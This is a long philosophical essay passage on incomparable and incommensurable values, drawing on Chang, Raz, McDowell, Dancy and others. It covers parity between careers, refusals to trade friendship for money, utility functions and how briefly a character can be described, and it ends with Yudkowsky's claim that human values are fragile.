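Even if Nora has no preference, she may be able to compare the two careers. Chang thinks two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative, but they worked in such different arts that it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

Chang argues that we can still compare Mozart with Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with a hopeless one. Mozart was clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Mozart must therefore also be comparable with the next-to-last sculptor, and so on back along the line to Michelangelo.

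This argument looks like the fallacy that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang answers that baldness, unlike comparability, comes in degrees. A critic could still say that the comparison gets harder as the sculptors improve, until at some vague point there is no longer an answer.

A list of Nora's preferences would have the same gap whether the two careers were on a par or incomparable, but her friends might be able to tell which from how she talks. If the careers were incomparable to her, she would have nothing to say about how one measures up to the other. If they are on a par, she can say that the firm would give her difficult arguments to win, that the orchestra would give her Brahms, and that she would be giving up a great deal either way. Her lack of a preference then comes from two things she has cared about for years, so it expresses her character no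 less than a preference could.

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of preference. Two options are on a par if a rational person may prefer either, whereas one is better if reason requires her to prefer it. On this account, Nora could come to prefer the orchestra without learning anything new or correcting a mistake. Chang has suggested that people can create reasons for an option by committing themselves to it when their existing reasons don't settle the choice.

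During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, suggest that such a choice leaves a person room to create an identity. If so, the student's choice would help to form his character rather than express a preference his character had already determined, and his friends might understand it better ten years later than on the day he made it.

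### An offer for a friend

Nora is willing to compare her careers, but Raz thinks a good friend or spouse would refuse to make some comparisons. He imagines somebody offering a married man a large sum of money to leave his wife for a month. Most people would find the offer insulting. In his view, this is because companionship partly consists in not treating it as comparable with money. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more. A man who takes the money makes no mistake in reasoning, but he has chosen a life in which he can't have that kind of companionship. Raz thinks the same is true of friends, and of parents and children.

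Chang disagrees. She imagines a billionaire offering her a million dollars, which she would spend on luxuries, to end her friendship with Eve. She thinks accepting would be wrong, but only because a close friendship is "emphatically" better than luxuries. Someone who judges that a friendship is worth more than one dollar has compared the two, and she hasn't lost her friends by doing so. We also think that selling a friend degrades the friendship but not the money. We couldn't explain this difference if the two were incomparable, because then neither would be better than the other.

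Chang thinks a good friend strongly prefers the friendship to a million dollars, so her preferences have no gap here. But this preference has limits. Chang thinks she should take the money if it would pay for an operation to save her mother's life, and that twenty million dollars is better than a casual friendship with someone she meets at the bus stop.

Raz could reply that friends needn't believe anything about how friendship compares with money, as long as they won't consider selling it. Chang doubts this too. Suppose someone offers her a million dollars to chop weeds in the Australian outback, and she knows that the distance will end her closeness to Eve. Most people would see nothing wrong with considering the offer. Chang can find no relevant difference between this offer and the billionaire's, so she concludes that it isn't wrong to consider the billionaire's either.

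The two cases do seem different, because the billionaire is paying for the end of the friendship. If Chang and Eve secretly stayed close, he would want his money back, while the owner of the weeds would have no complaint. So when Chang considers the billionaire's offer, she is considering selling the friendship, and Eve could reasonably mind this more than a move to Australia.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson offers a theory of why this should matter. She argues that people value things in different ways, for example by loving, respecting, admiring or using them, and that an action is rational if it adequately expresses the ways in which it makes sense to value the people and things involved. Someone who moves to Australia for work can still express her love for Eve in how she leaves, perhaps by visiting her first and promising to write, but it is much harder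 to express that love while selling the friendship.

Anderson also thinks there is often no good reason to compare the overall value of two things. If a woman could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she would normally ask what she owes to each of them, not which relationship is worth more. Anyone who set out to rank every work of art would be wasting his time. Chang replies that a teacher with only one gold star to award may have to compare a drawing of a dog with a papier-mâché Eiffel Tower. She is probably right that a practical need for comparison can arise almost anywhere, but this doesn't answer Anderson's point about the dying mother. We learn more about the daughter's character from her asking what she owed to each person than from a ranking, which would show at most that she chose her mother.

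Refusing to think about a good also has dangers. Chang compares it to climbing into a black box from which you can't see the reasons for getting out. If an old friend begins to bully you, you need to be able to ask whether the friendship is worth keeping. So a good friend probably dismisses the billionaire without much thought but can still notice when something has gone wrong in the friendship.

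### How long to think about a child's life

In experiments published in 2000 as *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested how people judge someone who hesitates over such a choice. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version of the story, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In another, he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving a second boy who was just as ill. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and took a long time.

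When Robert had to choose between two boys, participants thought better of him if he took a long time, whichever boy he saved. When he had to choose between Johnny and the money, they thought best of him if he quickly saved Johnny. They thought worse of him if he took a long time, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

When Robert quickly saves Johnny, he clearly ranks Johnny's life above the hospital's other needs, so these participants were not admiring him for lacking a preference. They seem to have liked him for not having to work out the ranking. They did not object to careful comparison in general, since they approved of it when he had to choose between two children. So the results support Raz's claim that people see good character in a refusal to consider some exchanges, but not his claim that the things exchanged are incomparable.

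The participants may not have judged Robert fairly. A million dollars' worth of equipment might save several children, and an administrator who never thought about them would be bad at his job. If the story had given those children names and ages, his choice might have looked more like the choice between two boys, and hesitation might have seemed right. Sometimes a person hesitates between a life and a sum of money because he is thinking of other people the money could save.

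### One scale for everything

In "Plato on Commensurability and Desire", Martha Nussbaum worries about what would happen to people who came to believe that all goods differ only in amount. She discusses a passage of the *Symposium* in which Diotima teaches that a lover should see the beauty of one body as akin to the beauty of every other. A man who saw his beloved this way would have no reason to refuse to exchange her for someone a little more beautiful. If she died, he would have lost an amount of something he could find elsewhere, and he would find it hard to grieve for her in particular.

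Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains the same worry with a more everyday example. If one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, and our feelings matched the value of things, we should feel about our children what we feel about our holidays, only more strongly. Nussbaum thinks people who saw all goods as measurable in one unit would have much flatter emotional lives.

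Henry Richardson makes a related point about the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her two children will live. A loving parent cherishes what is unique in each child, and Richardson thinks the choice is tragic because Sophie can't adequately represent both children's value on one scale. The small improvement argument seems to support him. If the children were exactly equal in value to her, the offer of a warm coat with one of them should settle the matter, but we would be horrified by a mother who chose on that basis.

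However, having a utility function doesn't commit anyone to Diotima's view of beauty. Ana has one for her three jobs, but she needn't see them as different amounts of the same thing, and she may still miss the village if she ends up in research. Michael Stocker points out that people can feel torn even between two pleasures, such as a languorous one and a piquant one, so ranking options needn't end regret. Sophie's preferences could also be coherent if we count "saved for the sake of a coat" as a different and much worse outcome than "saved". That seems a fair description, since she would be ashamed of it for the rest of her life. Redescribing the outcome this way doesn't help with Nora, who would feel no shame about taking a salary into account.

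Two psychologists reject the single scale for much more ordinary choices. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a university that must choose between two candidates for a post:

| | h-index (a measure of research output and citations) | Teaching score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 62 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 40 | 7 |

We can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers. But Walasek and Brown think there is no further value, such as "academic quality", by which to judge whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. They set aside gambles and forbidden trades, and argue that people lack a common currency even for choosing between cameras, apartments and jobs.

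They admit that it is hard to prove that a common currency doesn't exist, so they try to show that several puzzling findings would be easier to understand without one. For example, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have in the experiment. People also switch from preferring one option to preferring another when the setting changes slightly. This would make sense if the setting changed which value they were judging by, just as a hungry person and a thirsty person choose different snacks.

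If Walasek and Brown are right, someone who cares about several values can't weigh them against each other. She has to decide by one alone or count how many favour each option. Counting can easily lead to circular preferences, as it did when Marta preferred whichever apartment was better in more respects. Walasek and Brown accept this and think it helps explain why people's choices are so often inconsistent.

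But some of these findings have more ordinary explanations. Few people have practice in pricing pain, so they may take whatever sum the experimenter has just given them as a clue. And suppose that Candidate A's teaching score were 6.9 instead of 4. Nearly every committee that cared about both research and teaching would then appoint her, because she would be far better at research and barely worse at teaching. So people can weigh two values when the difference in one is large and the difference in the other is tiny. As Chang points out, things can be comparable without having a common unit of measurement. The candidates in the table may be on a par, in which case the committee's preferences have a gap there but not in many other cases.

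### Goods that always come first

Some people who refuse to trade think that no amount of one good could make up for losing any of another. John Stuart Mill seems to have thought this about what he called higher pleasures, such as those of great literature. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, gives the usual reading of Mill: A is a higher pleasure than B if most people who have experienced both prefer any amount of A, however small, to any amount of B, however large. He calls this reading "almost correct" because he thinks it misleading to speak of *amounts* of a higher pleasure. Such a ranking works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

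Surprisingly, a utility function can represent this ranking if chance plays no part and we count the higher pleasure in whole units. Let the utility of p poems and d desserts be

u(p, d) = p + d/(d + 1).

A poem is then worth 1, one dessert 0.5 and nine desserts 0.9. No number of desserts reaches 1, so a person with this utility function always prefers a single poem to any number of desserts. But she will trade once lotteries are involved. She would give up an 85% chance of a poem for nine desserts, because that chance has an expected utility of only 0.85.

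Someone who gave poems absolute priority would not do this. She would prefer any chance of a poem, however small, to any number of desserts, and this breaks the continuity axiom. She prefers a poem to a dessert and a dessert to nothing. Continuity therefore requires some probability p at which

p(poem) + (1 − p)(nothing) ∼ dessert.

For every p above 0, she prefers the lottery because it offers some chance of a poem. When p is 0, the lottery gives her nothing, so she prefers the dessert. No probability therefore makes the two equally good. She can still satisfy the other three axioms, for instance by always choosing the higher expected number of poems and using desserts only to break ties. Unlike Nora, she has no gaps in her preferences.

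It would be hard to live by giving one good absolute priority. Other goods would count only to break ties, and there would hardly ever be a tie, because almost everything we do slightly changes our chances of losing something important. Chang notes that sensible people cross busy roads to buy dessert, and she thinks we should also reject absolute priority for friendship. If every bit of friendship came before every sum of money, we would have to prefer a cup of coffee with Eve today to twenty million dollars that could help many people, even if we could have coffee with her tomorrow. Chang would give priority only to friendship of a certain closeness, and only over luxuries.

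A refusal to trade can also come from a vice. Millgram describes Mill's explanation of misers, which draws on his father's psychology. The miser associates five dollars with each thing it could buy, and the pleasantness of all these things attaches to the money, until he wants the money more than any one of them. He forgets, in effect, that he can spend it only once. Mill thought people could come to value justice above other goods by the same process, but without the mistake, because the security that justice provides isn't used up when we enjoy something under its protection. The miser and the just person both refuse to trade, and we can tell them apart only by what they are protecting and why.

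### They still have to choose

A defender of completeness can point out that Nora will end up doing something. If she joins the orchestra, she has chosen it over the law job with the raise, and an economist can record this as a preference. He could also estimate the dollar value someone places on a friendship from what she spends on train tickets to see her friend, the evenings of paid work she gives up for her, and thousands of similar choices, even if she finds the idea offensive.

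A single choice shows at most that Nora didn't prefer the law job. To learn more, we would have to raise its salary until she switched. Suppose that if she were already in the orchestra, she would leave for the firm only if it paid $30,000 a year more than it first offered. But if she had started at the firm, she would have left only if the orchestra had paid $30,000 a year more than it first offered. No single ranking of the jobs and salaries fits both facts. Someone with a gap in her preferences would behave like this if she stayed where she was whenever she had no preference. A defender of a single ranking could explain her behavior by the trouble of moving and count that trouble as part of the outcomes. That may be right for some people, but we could check by offering to arrange the move for her.

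The amount a person spends on train tickets to see a friend is poor evidence of what she would accept to give up the friendship, because buying the tickets expresses affection and selling the friendship would express something close to contempt. Her preferences may still be coherent, since losing a friend and selling one can count as different outcomes.

Another reply is that the refusal is admirable, but because of its effects. People are bad at comparing a friend with a million dollars while somebody is offering them the money. If others learn that you consider such offers, you will probably get more of them, and your friends will trust you less. It therefore makes sense to adopt a rule of never considering them, and someone with perfectly coherent preferences could do so for exactly these reasons.

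Some evidence suggests that people follow a rule, without calculating a trade-off, when they choose between things they normally trade and things they don't. Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas reached this conclusion in 2001 from experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on choices between money, ordinary goods, and things such as friendship that lose some of their value if people trade them. Participants tended to choose the things that people don't normally trade, and they found it easiest to choose between these and money.

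This explains well why refusing is useful, and perhaps why parents teach their children to refuse, but it would poorly describe how a good friend thinks. If Eve learned that you had turned down the billionaire because your rule has better results in the long run, she would wonder what you would do if it stopped having them. But the defender can say that good friends never think of selling each other, and that this is good partly because of its effects, even if the friends don't have those effects in mind.

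### Trading down

Gaps in a person's preferences also seem to make her easy to exploit. Suppose Nora has accepted the law job with the raise. An agent offers her the orchestra job instead, and since she doesn't prefer either, she agrees. He then offers her the law job without the raise in exchange for the orchestra job, and she agrees for the same reason. She has lost $1,000 a year in two trades, neither of which went against her preferences. By cutting the pay of each job in turn, the agent could keep going for a long time.

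Broome doubts that this is a serious problem, because people change their minds about careers. If Nora now rejects her earlier choice, it isn't puzzling that she ends up with less money. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that nobody succeeds as a lawyer or a clarinettist without sticking at it for years, so the reasons in favour of each career are also reasons against constantly switching. But these answers work only for choices like careers, and wouldn't help someone with a similar gap between two paintings that she could swap every morning.

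A simple policy would protect Nora in either case. She should accept any offer she prefers to what she has, but never one she likes less than something she has already passed up. She may trade the law job with the raise for the orchestra, but she must then turn down the law job without the raise.

She can always follow this policy. Suppose that she has followed it so far, so that she prefers nothing she has passed up to what she has now. When a new offer comes, there are two possibilities:

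- She doesn't prefer the offer to what she has. Then she can keep what she has, and there is still nothing she has passed up that she prefers to it.
- She prefers the offer. Then she can take it, because she can't prefer anything she has passed up to the offer. If she did, then by transitivity she would also prefer it to what she has now, and we assumed that there was no such thing.

Whenever the offers stop, she doesn't prefer anything else she could have had to what she has. Her preferences don't have to be complete for the policy to work, but they do have to be transitive, so it wouldn't help someone with circular preferences.

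Under this policy, what Nora may accept depends on what she has had before. Once she has given up the law job with the raise, she acts as if she preferred the orchestra to the law job without the raise. But if she had started in the orchestra and never been offered the raise, the policy would have let her move to the law job without it. That move would have suggested the opposite ranking, though she cared about exactly the same things. This is a reason to doubt a defender of completeness who says that Nora's choices show she has acquired a ranking.

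Chang's idea that people create reasons by committing themselves might explain why Nora should stay in the orchestra. Anders Herlitz objects that theories with a second step of this kind can violate contraction consistency, the condition the polite guest broke when she declined the last apple. He thinks such theories may then permit exploitation again, unless we add further conditions to the second step.

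### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function fits Nora, but two of them together can. Suppose her ideal job would be playing in an orchestra and also handling its contracts, and that she would hate telephone sales. We give these utilities of 1 and 0. One function then leans towards the law and the other towards music:

| | Ideal job | Law with raise | Law | Orchestra | Telephone sales |
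|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards law | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Leaning towards music | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |

Nora prefers one lottery to another only if it has a higher expected utility on both functions. Both rank the law job with the raise above the law job without it, so she prefers the one with the raise. One function ranks both law jobs above the orchestra and the other ranks them below it, so she has no preference between the orchestra and either law job.

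We can also ask Nora the kind of question we used to measure Ana's utilities. Suppose she must choose between the law job and a lottery that gives her either her ideal job or telephone sales. She prefers the law job when the chance of her ideal job is 50%, and the lottery when it is 80%. Between 60% and 70% she has no preference, so her answers give a range for the law job's utility instead of a single number like Ana's.

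In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. So we can give up completeness and keep much of the formal theory, including the averaging of utilities. For example, we can work out that Nora prefers a coin toss between the orchestra and the law job with the raise to the same toss without the raise, because the first averages 0.655 and the second 0.65 on both functions.

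We can no longer simply choose the best option, because there may not be one. Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that isn't worse than another. Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits only options that are best according to at least one of the relevant considerations. The two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose Nora could work part-time at the firm and play in a band at weekends, with a utility of 0.62 on both functions. Sen's rule permits this because it beats the law job on one function and the orchestra on the other, but Levi's rule excludes it because it is best on neither. It wouldn't be best on any average of the two functions either, because the law job or the orchestra would always score at least 0.65. But if Nora chose it because she couldn't bear to give up either the law or music completely, her friends would easily understand her. Levi's rule could take that concern into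 account only if we added it to her utilities.

Chang raises a deeper objection, that no set of functions can capture parity, because each function in the set ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equally good. When the functions disagree about two options, we know that Nora has no preference between them, but not whether she could compare them.

Sets of functions also don't help with the friend who turns down the billionaire. If every function ranks Eve above the million dollars, the friend has an ordinary preference, and we can't tell from the functions whether the friend had to think about it.

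## Can a character that fits no formula still be understood and learned?

Two utility functions are enough to describe Nora's preferences about five jobs. Describing everything a person cares about could take far more, and some philosophers think no formula could do it. To judge that claim, we need a way to measure how long a description is.

### Twenty jobs in 61 bits

Suppose Ana ranks twenty jobs from best to worst, without ties. Any of the twenty could come top, any of the other nineteen could come next, and so on, so the number of possible rankings is

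20! = 20 × 19 × … × 2 × 1,

or about 2.4 billion billion. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a well-chosen question halves the number of rankings that hers could be. Singling hers out takes about log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits, roughly the information in thirteen letters typed at random.

Her ranking may follow a rule, though. Suppose she cares only about how long she keeps her patients, how rural the job is and how much independence it gives her. We score every job on these three features, multiply each score by a weight, and rank the jobs by their totals. If each weight has 128 possible values, stating one takes 7 bits and stating all three takes 21. Anyone who knows the scores can work out the whole ranking from about a third of the information.

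We can shorten very few rankings in this way. There are 2²¹ ways to set the weights, about 2.1 million, so the rule can produce at most one in 1.2 trillion of the possible rankings. Other kinds of rule would cover other rankings, but not many in total. Any language we choose has fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions of 50 bits or less, so fewer than one ranking in a thousand has a description that saves at least eleven bits.

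A coherent person could have any of these rankings, so most coherent rankings have no compact summary. We can infer little about Ana from this, because people don't form their preferences at random. If her preferences have a compact summary, it is because of what she cares about.

The figure of 21 bits also leaves out the scores. If each score takes 3 bits, the three scores for each of twenty jobs take 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 bits, about three times as much as listing the ranking. The rule is therefore compact only for someone who already knows the scores. It saves far more when there are many jobs and anyone can read their features off the advertisement. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible jobs. An arbitrary ranking of those jobs takes about 8,770 bits, while ten weights take 70.

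### Concerns that form no system

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, discusses Aristotle's remark that people's choices distinguish their characters better than their actions do. He thinks this makes sense only if "choice" covers a person's view of what to aim at in life. A self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character because they make his misconceptions obvious. So to summarise someone's character, we would have to summarise their view of how to live.

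Wiggins doubts that any theory can do this. *Needs, Values, Truth*, a discussion of his book of that name, quotes him as denying that a person's concerns form "a closed, complete, consistent system". This contrasts with theories, at least as old as Plato's *Protagoras*, on which practical reasoning is a kind of calculation. If they were right, people would need information and arithmetic to decide well, but not wisdom.

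Wiggins's sentence combines several claims. Concerns might be inconsistent, or there might be gaps between them, as there are for Nora. Or they might not be closed, meaning that a new situation can always bring in something that wasn't on the list. It is easy to slide from one claim of this kind to another, and three in particular need separating:

| Claim about a person's values | Someone it would fit | Rule that captures her preferences |
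|---|---|---|
| They are inconsistent | Marta, with her circle of apartments | A short one: take whichever is better on more counts |
| They are complex | A coherent person with 1,024 unrelated utilities | A long one: the list of utilities |
| No rule captures them | A kind person, according to John McDowell | None |

The claim in the last row has to be about an unlimited range of situations, most of which nobody has thought of yet. It couldn't hold for a fixed set of options, such as twenty jobs, because a person's ranking of those jobs is itself a rule that describes their preferences.

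McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that if someone tried to write down a virtuous person's view of how to live as a set of rules, however subtle, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would strike her as wrong. She may have changed her mind, but the rules may instead have misstated her view all along. McDowell suggests that Wiggins sometimes fails to distinguish these two possibilities, though he admits that the line between them isn't sharp.

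Ana's friends could easily end up in this position. They say she wants to know how her patients' lives turn out. Then a patient moves away to escape a violent husband and asks the practice not to look for her, and Ana doesn't look. So the friends add "unless the patient wants to be left alone". A month later, a depressed teenager tells Ana to leave him alone, and she rings him that evening. The friends could add an exception to the exception, but they understood her before they added anything, and neither case surprised them.

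McDowell's example is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for the friend and her awareness that he needs comfort seem to explain what she does, but they would also explain it if she thought she ought to be somewhere else and went to him anyway. To see the visit as an expression of how she thinks one should live, we have to know why she acted on this concern rather than another. A ranking of her concerns would tell us, but McDowell thinks no ranking drawn up in advance could cover every predicament. Instead, her friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters, and we understand her when we can see the situation as she does, or at least follow how she sees it.

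McDowell adds that the other facts may have no weight at all for a virtuous person in that situation. Someone who sees the danger as a reason to run, but decides he has a better reason to stay, is self-controlled. A courageous man doesn't see the danger as a reason to run at all, much as a good friend doesn't weigh the billionaire's million. A formula with fixed weights has trouble capturing this, because the same man does treat danger as a reason to look both ways before crossing a road. A more elaborate formula might do better, because McDowell allows that the size of the risk affects whether courage requires facing it. But it would reach the right answer through a calculation that the courageous man doesn't make.

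McDowell gives little direct evidence that the exceptions never run out. He says it should seem so to "an unprejudiced eye", and spends most of his effort on the prejudice that nobody can be acting consistently unless a formula guides him. In an example he borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote or said earlier fits both what we expected and what he did. So when we feel sure that an ordinary pupil will write 1002, we haven't detected a mechanism in him that guarantees it. McDowell thinks our confidence rests on the interests, reactions and sense of similarity that human beings share.

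If that is right, a kind person can be consistent from case to case even if nobody can write down a formula for what they do. But the argument doesn't show that kindness has no formula, because adding 2 depends on shared reactions as much as kindness does, and it has one.

### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy offers a more specific reason to expect formulas to fail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if one is protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the promise was to break one's next three promises. Wiping a torturer's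 brow would be considerate, but that wouldn't make it any better. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or neither.

These cases refute any rule that adds up fixed weights, but they are compatible with utility functions, which can give the same joke a high utility at a party and a low one at a funeral. A compact summary is still possible too. With ten features, we could give each of the 45 pairs its own effect on top of the ten weights. That would take 55 numbers, or 385 bits at 7 bits each, which is still far less than 8,770. A feature could then count for or against an option depending on which other features are present, as long as the effect of each pair didn't depend on a third feature.

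To rule out a compact summary, Dancy needs to show that one consideration can change the force of another in more ways than we could ever list. He imagines a defender of principles trying to repair "keep your promises". She adds the condition that the promised act must not be immoral, then that the promise must not have been extracted by threats, and the list has no obvious end. He concedes that she may eventually reach a version that nobody can think of a counterexample to.

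Dancy would still object that her long principle isn't a reason. If Ana drives a patient to a funeral because she promised, her reason is the promise. The fact that nobody threatened her into promising is an "enabling condition", without which the promise would have been no reason to go. But it isn't part of what she sees in going. This distinction matters a good deal for intelligibility, because we learn from Ana's reason what moves her, and from the conditions only when it would stop moving her. Still, a summary that included every reason and condition would predict what she does, so the distinction doesn't show that such a summary is impossible.

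Richard Holton's version of particularism fits the argument better. He holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If the same were true of Ana, we could always write a rule that fits everything she has done so far, but some later case would always require another.

The word "finite" matters because an infinitely long list, pairing every possible situation with a verdict, would never go wrong. This follows from a claim that nearly everyone in this debate accepts, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Frank Jackson argues from the same claim that every ethical word has an equivalent in purely descriptive language. Robert Brandom points out in his notes on Jackson's work that Jackson allows this equivalent to be infinitely long. The second Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy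 entry reports that both sides refuse to call such a list a principle, since it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. If we did count it as a formula, every possible character would have one, even the character of someone who decided everything by tossing coins.

### Learning from a few examples

Jackson, with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, also gives the best argument against Dancy and McDowell. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) describes how someone's verdict may change as she hears more. She thinks a man acted wrongly when she learns that he broke a promise, changes her mind when she learns that he did it to save a life, and changes it back when she learns that many more people died as a result. Her judgement depends on the facts, and it would be strange if it did so without following any pattern.

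Their main argument, as Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports it, is about learning:

1. A child hears other people call a limited number of actions kind or cruel.
2. She goes on to apply these words to actions that nobody has shown her, and competent speakers mostly agree with her.
3. She couldn't do this unless the actions she calls kind had something in common that she had picked up.
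4. So there is a pattern in those actions, though it may be enormously complex and may have the form "this or that or the other".

The argument seems to apply also to knowing a person. Ana's friends have watched her in perhaps a few hundred situations, and they can tell straight away how she would feel about a practice that moves its doctors every six months, so they must have learned something about her from those situations.

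McDowell agrees it is remarkable that a pupil can hear what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and then manage new ones alone. But he thinks a hidden formula makes this harder to explain, because the pupil would have to guess, from the same few instances, a formula that none of her teachers could state. He prefers to say that, among creatures who share human nature and a way of life, a few examples can change which similarities a person notices. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and see what they had in common without understanding why they were acts of piety.

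Dancy compares what a morally experienced person knows to what we know about the word "and". We understand "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder", although neither sentence joins two statements that are true separately. He thinks we know a range of contributions the word can make, with no core meaning behind them. Similarly, an adolescent who sees the importance of tact on one occasion learns what kind of difference tact can make. Next time, she checks whether it makes that difference again, without assuming that it must.

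Nate Jackson (2016) is sympathetic to particularism but thinks it would face a serious objection if it couldn't make sense of moral education, so he draws on John Dewey's philosophy of education. Dancy's account describes what the adolescent does next time but doesn't explain why she tends to get the answer right. If nothing in the earlier case guided her, she would only be lucky. Something about her and the situations she meets must explain her success, and to that extent the learnability argument seems correct. Whether it threatens McDowell's view depends on what sort of pattern people can learn.

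### Must the pattern be short, statable or numerical?

According to Tsu, Jay Garfield argues that any common feature we could learn would have to be short and clear, because our minds are limited. Yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for the word "game". Tsu concludes that we may reasonably doubt whether such a feature exists.

We can roughly estimate how much a child could learn from other people's verdicts. Suppose she hears ten yes-or-no verdicts a day for fifteen years, which makes 54,750 in total. If we hold fixed her inborn nature and the situations she meets, the verdicts could lead her to at most 2^54,750 different outlooks, so about 55,000 bits are enough to specify the one she ends up with. That is about four pages of random letters, which is much longer than any principle in a book of moral philosophy but still finite.

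But those four pages specify the child's outlook only together with her nature and all the situations she met, just as Ana's three weights specified her ranking only together with the scores. Someone who knew nothing about human beings would also need a description of the child, which could be longer than any book. So Garfield is right that what we learn must be short in a way, but it need only be short for a creature that already has most of what it needs. Similarly, the ten words Ana's friends use about her work because the people who hear them already know what it is to be curious about someone and why a frightened woman might not want to be found.

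A pattern can also be learnable even if nobody can state it. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street but could say almost nothing about how they do it, and computer models trained on examples can likewise sort new cases by patterns that nobody wrote down. This weakens Garfield's point that nobody has stated what games have in common. It also weakens McDowell's suggestion that a learner who picked up a formula would have to be guessing at one, since people who recognise a walk aren't guessing at anything. McDowell could rightly reply that a pattern nobody can state doesn't help anyone who hopes to replace judgement with rules.

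Tsu describes two accounts of learning that don't require all the cases to share a feature. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn what is typical of a category. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which would be odd if they were checking both against one definition. John Horty thinks people learn defaults, which are generalisations that hold until something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the inference when we hear that Tweety is a penguin.

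Both accounts fit what we know of Ana fairly well. Her friends may compare a new situation with a few typical episodes, or they may assume that she will want to know how things turned out unless something stops her. Neither method uses utilities. Even if a utility function fits her preferences, her friends didn't learn it. Both methods are patterns in an ordinary sense, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept them if they dropped the demand for a feature common to every case.

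*Naturalism and Normativity* notes that Frank Jackson himself allows that moral properties could be descriptive properties without forming a pattern in descriptive terms, in which case we might need ethical language in practice. "Cruel" would then be a short word for something too long to spell out in other terms. Words for character may be similar. "Ana is loyal to people she has looked after" can be brief because the hearer already knows so much about loyalty.

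If a character can fit no formula, someone whose conduct is merely arbitrary could falsely claim to have a character of that kind. McDowell says that in disputes about particular cases we may end up asking "But don't you see?", and a fraud can ask that too. McDowell thinks a skilful description of the case can still sometimes bring the other person round, although it won't compel him as a proof would.

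We can also test whether a person's choices express a character that others can recognize. We could take twenty situations in which Ana's colleagues divide about evenly over what to do, and ask a friend to predict Ana's choice in each. Someone who tossed a coin would get seventeen or more right only about once in 800 attempts. If several friends each did that well independently, they would have learned something real about Ana, even if they explained her choices differently and all their explanations had exceptions. If they did no better than the coin, we should doubt that her choices in those situations express a character at all. McDowell could accept this test because it doesn't require anyone to state a formula.

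### A formula with no short version

Someone can believe in utility functions and still deny that human values can be summarised briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, holds that no short computer program could specify what humans value. He thinks evolution left us with many separate desires that don't reduce to one another. He also warns against "fake utility functions", simple formulas, such as maximising happiness, that people present as the whole of what matters.

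*Against utility functions*, an online discussion among readers of his work, opens with the complaint that people still make this mistake, thinking they know their own utility function and drawing bizarre conclusions about what they ought to do. One participant replies that utility functions are still needed to define ideal rationality, but that we shouldn't act as if we had them until we know how to derive correct ones. On this view, coherence is a good ideal, but it is dangerous to write down a short formula and trust it.

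In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky also claims that leaving out a single part of what we value could ruin everything. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. He says that more than one value would be this bad to leave out, but not that every value would.

Whether he is right depends on how the parts of value combine, as well as on how many there are. Suppose a planner divides nine units of effort among pleasure, friendship and variety, giving them x, y and z units. If the value of the result is xyz, the best plan gives each of them 3, for a value of 27. A planner who leaves variety out of the formula will give 4.5 to each of the other two, and the value will be zero. But if the value is √x + √y + √z, the best plan scores about 5.2 and the plan without variety about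 4.2, a loss of 18%. Only the first formula is fragile, though both have three parts. Variety seems to matter more in the way the first formula describes, because it is hard to see what pleasure or friendship would be worth in the ten-thousandth repetition of the same afternoon.

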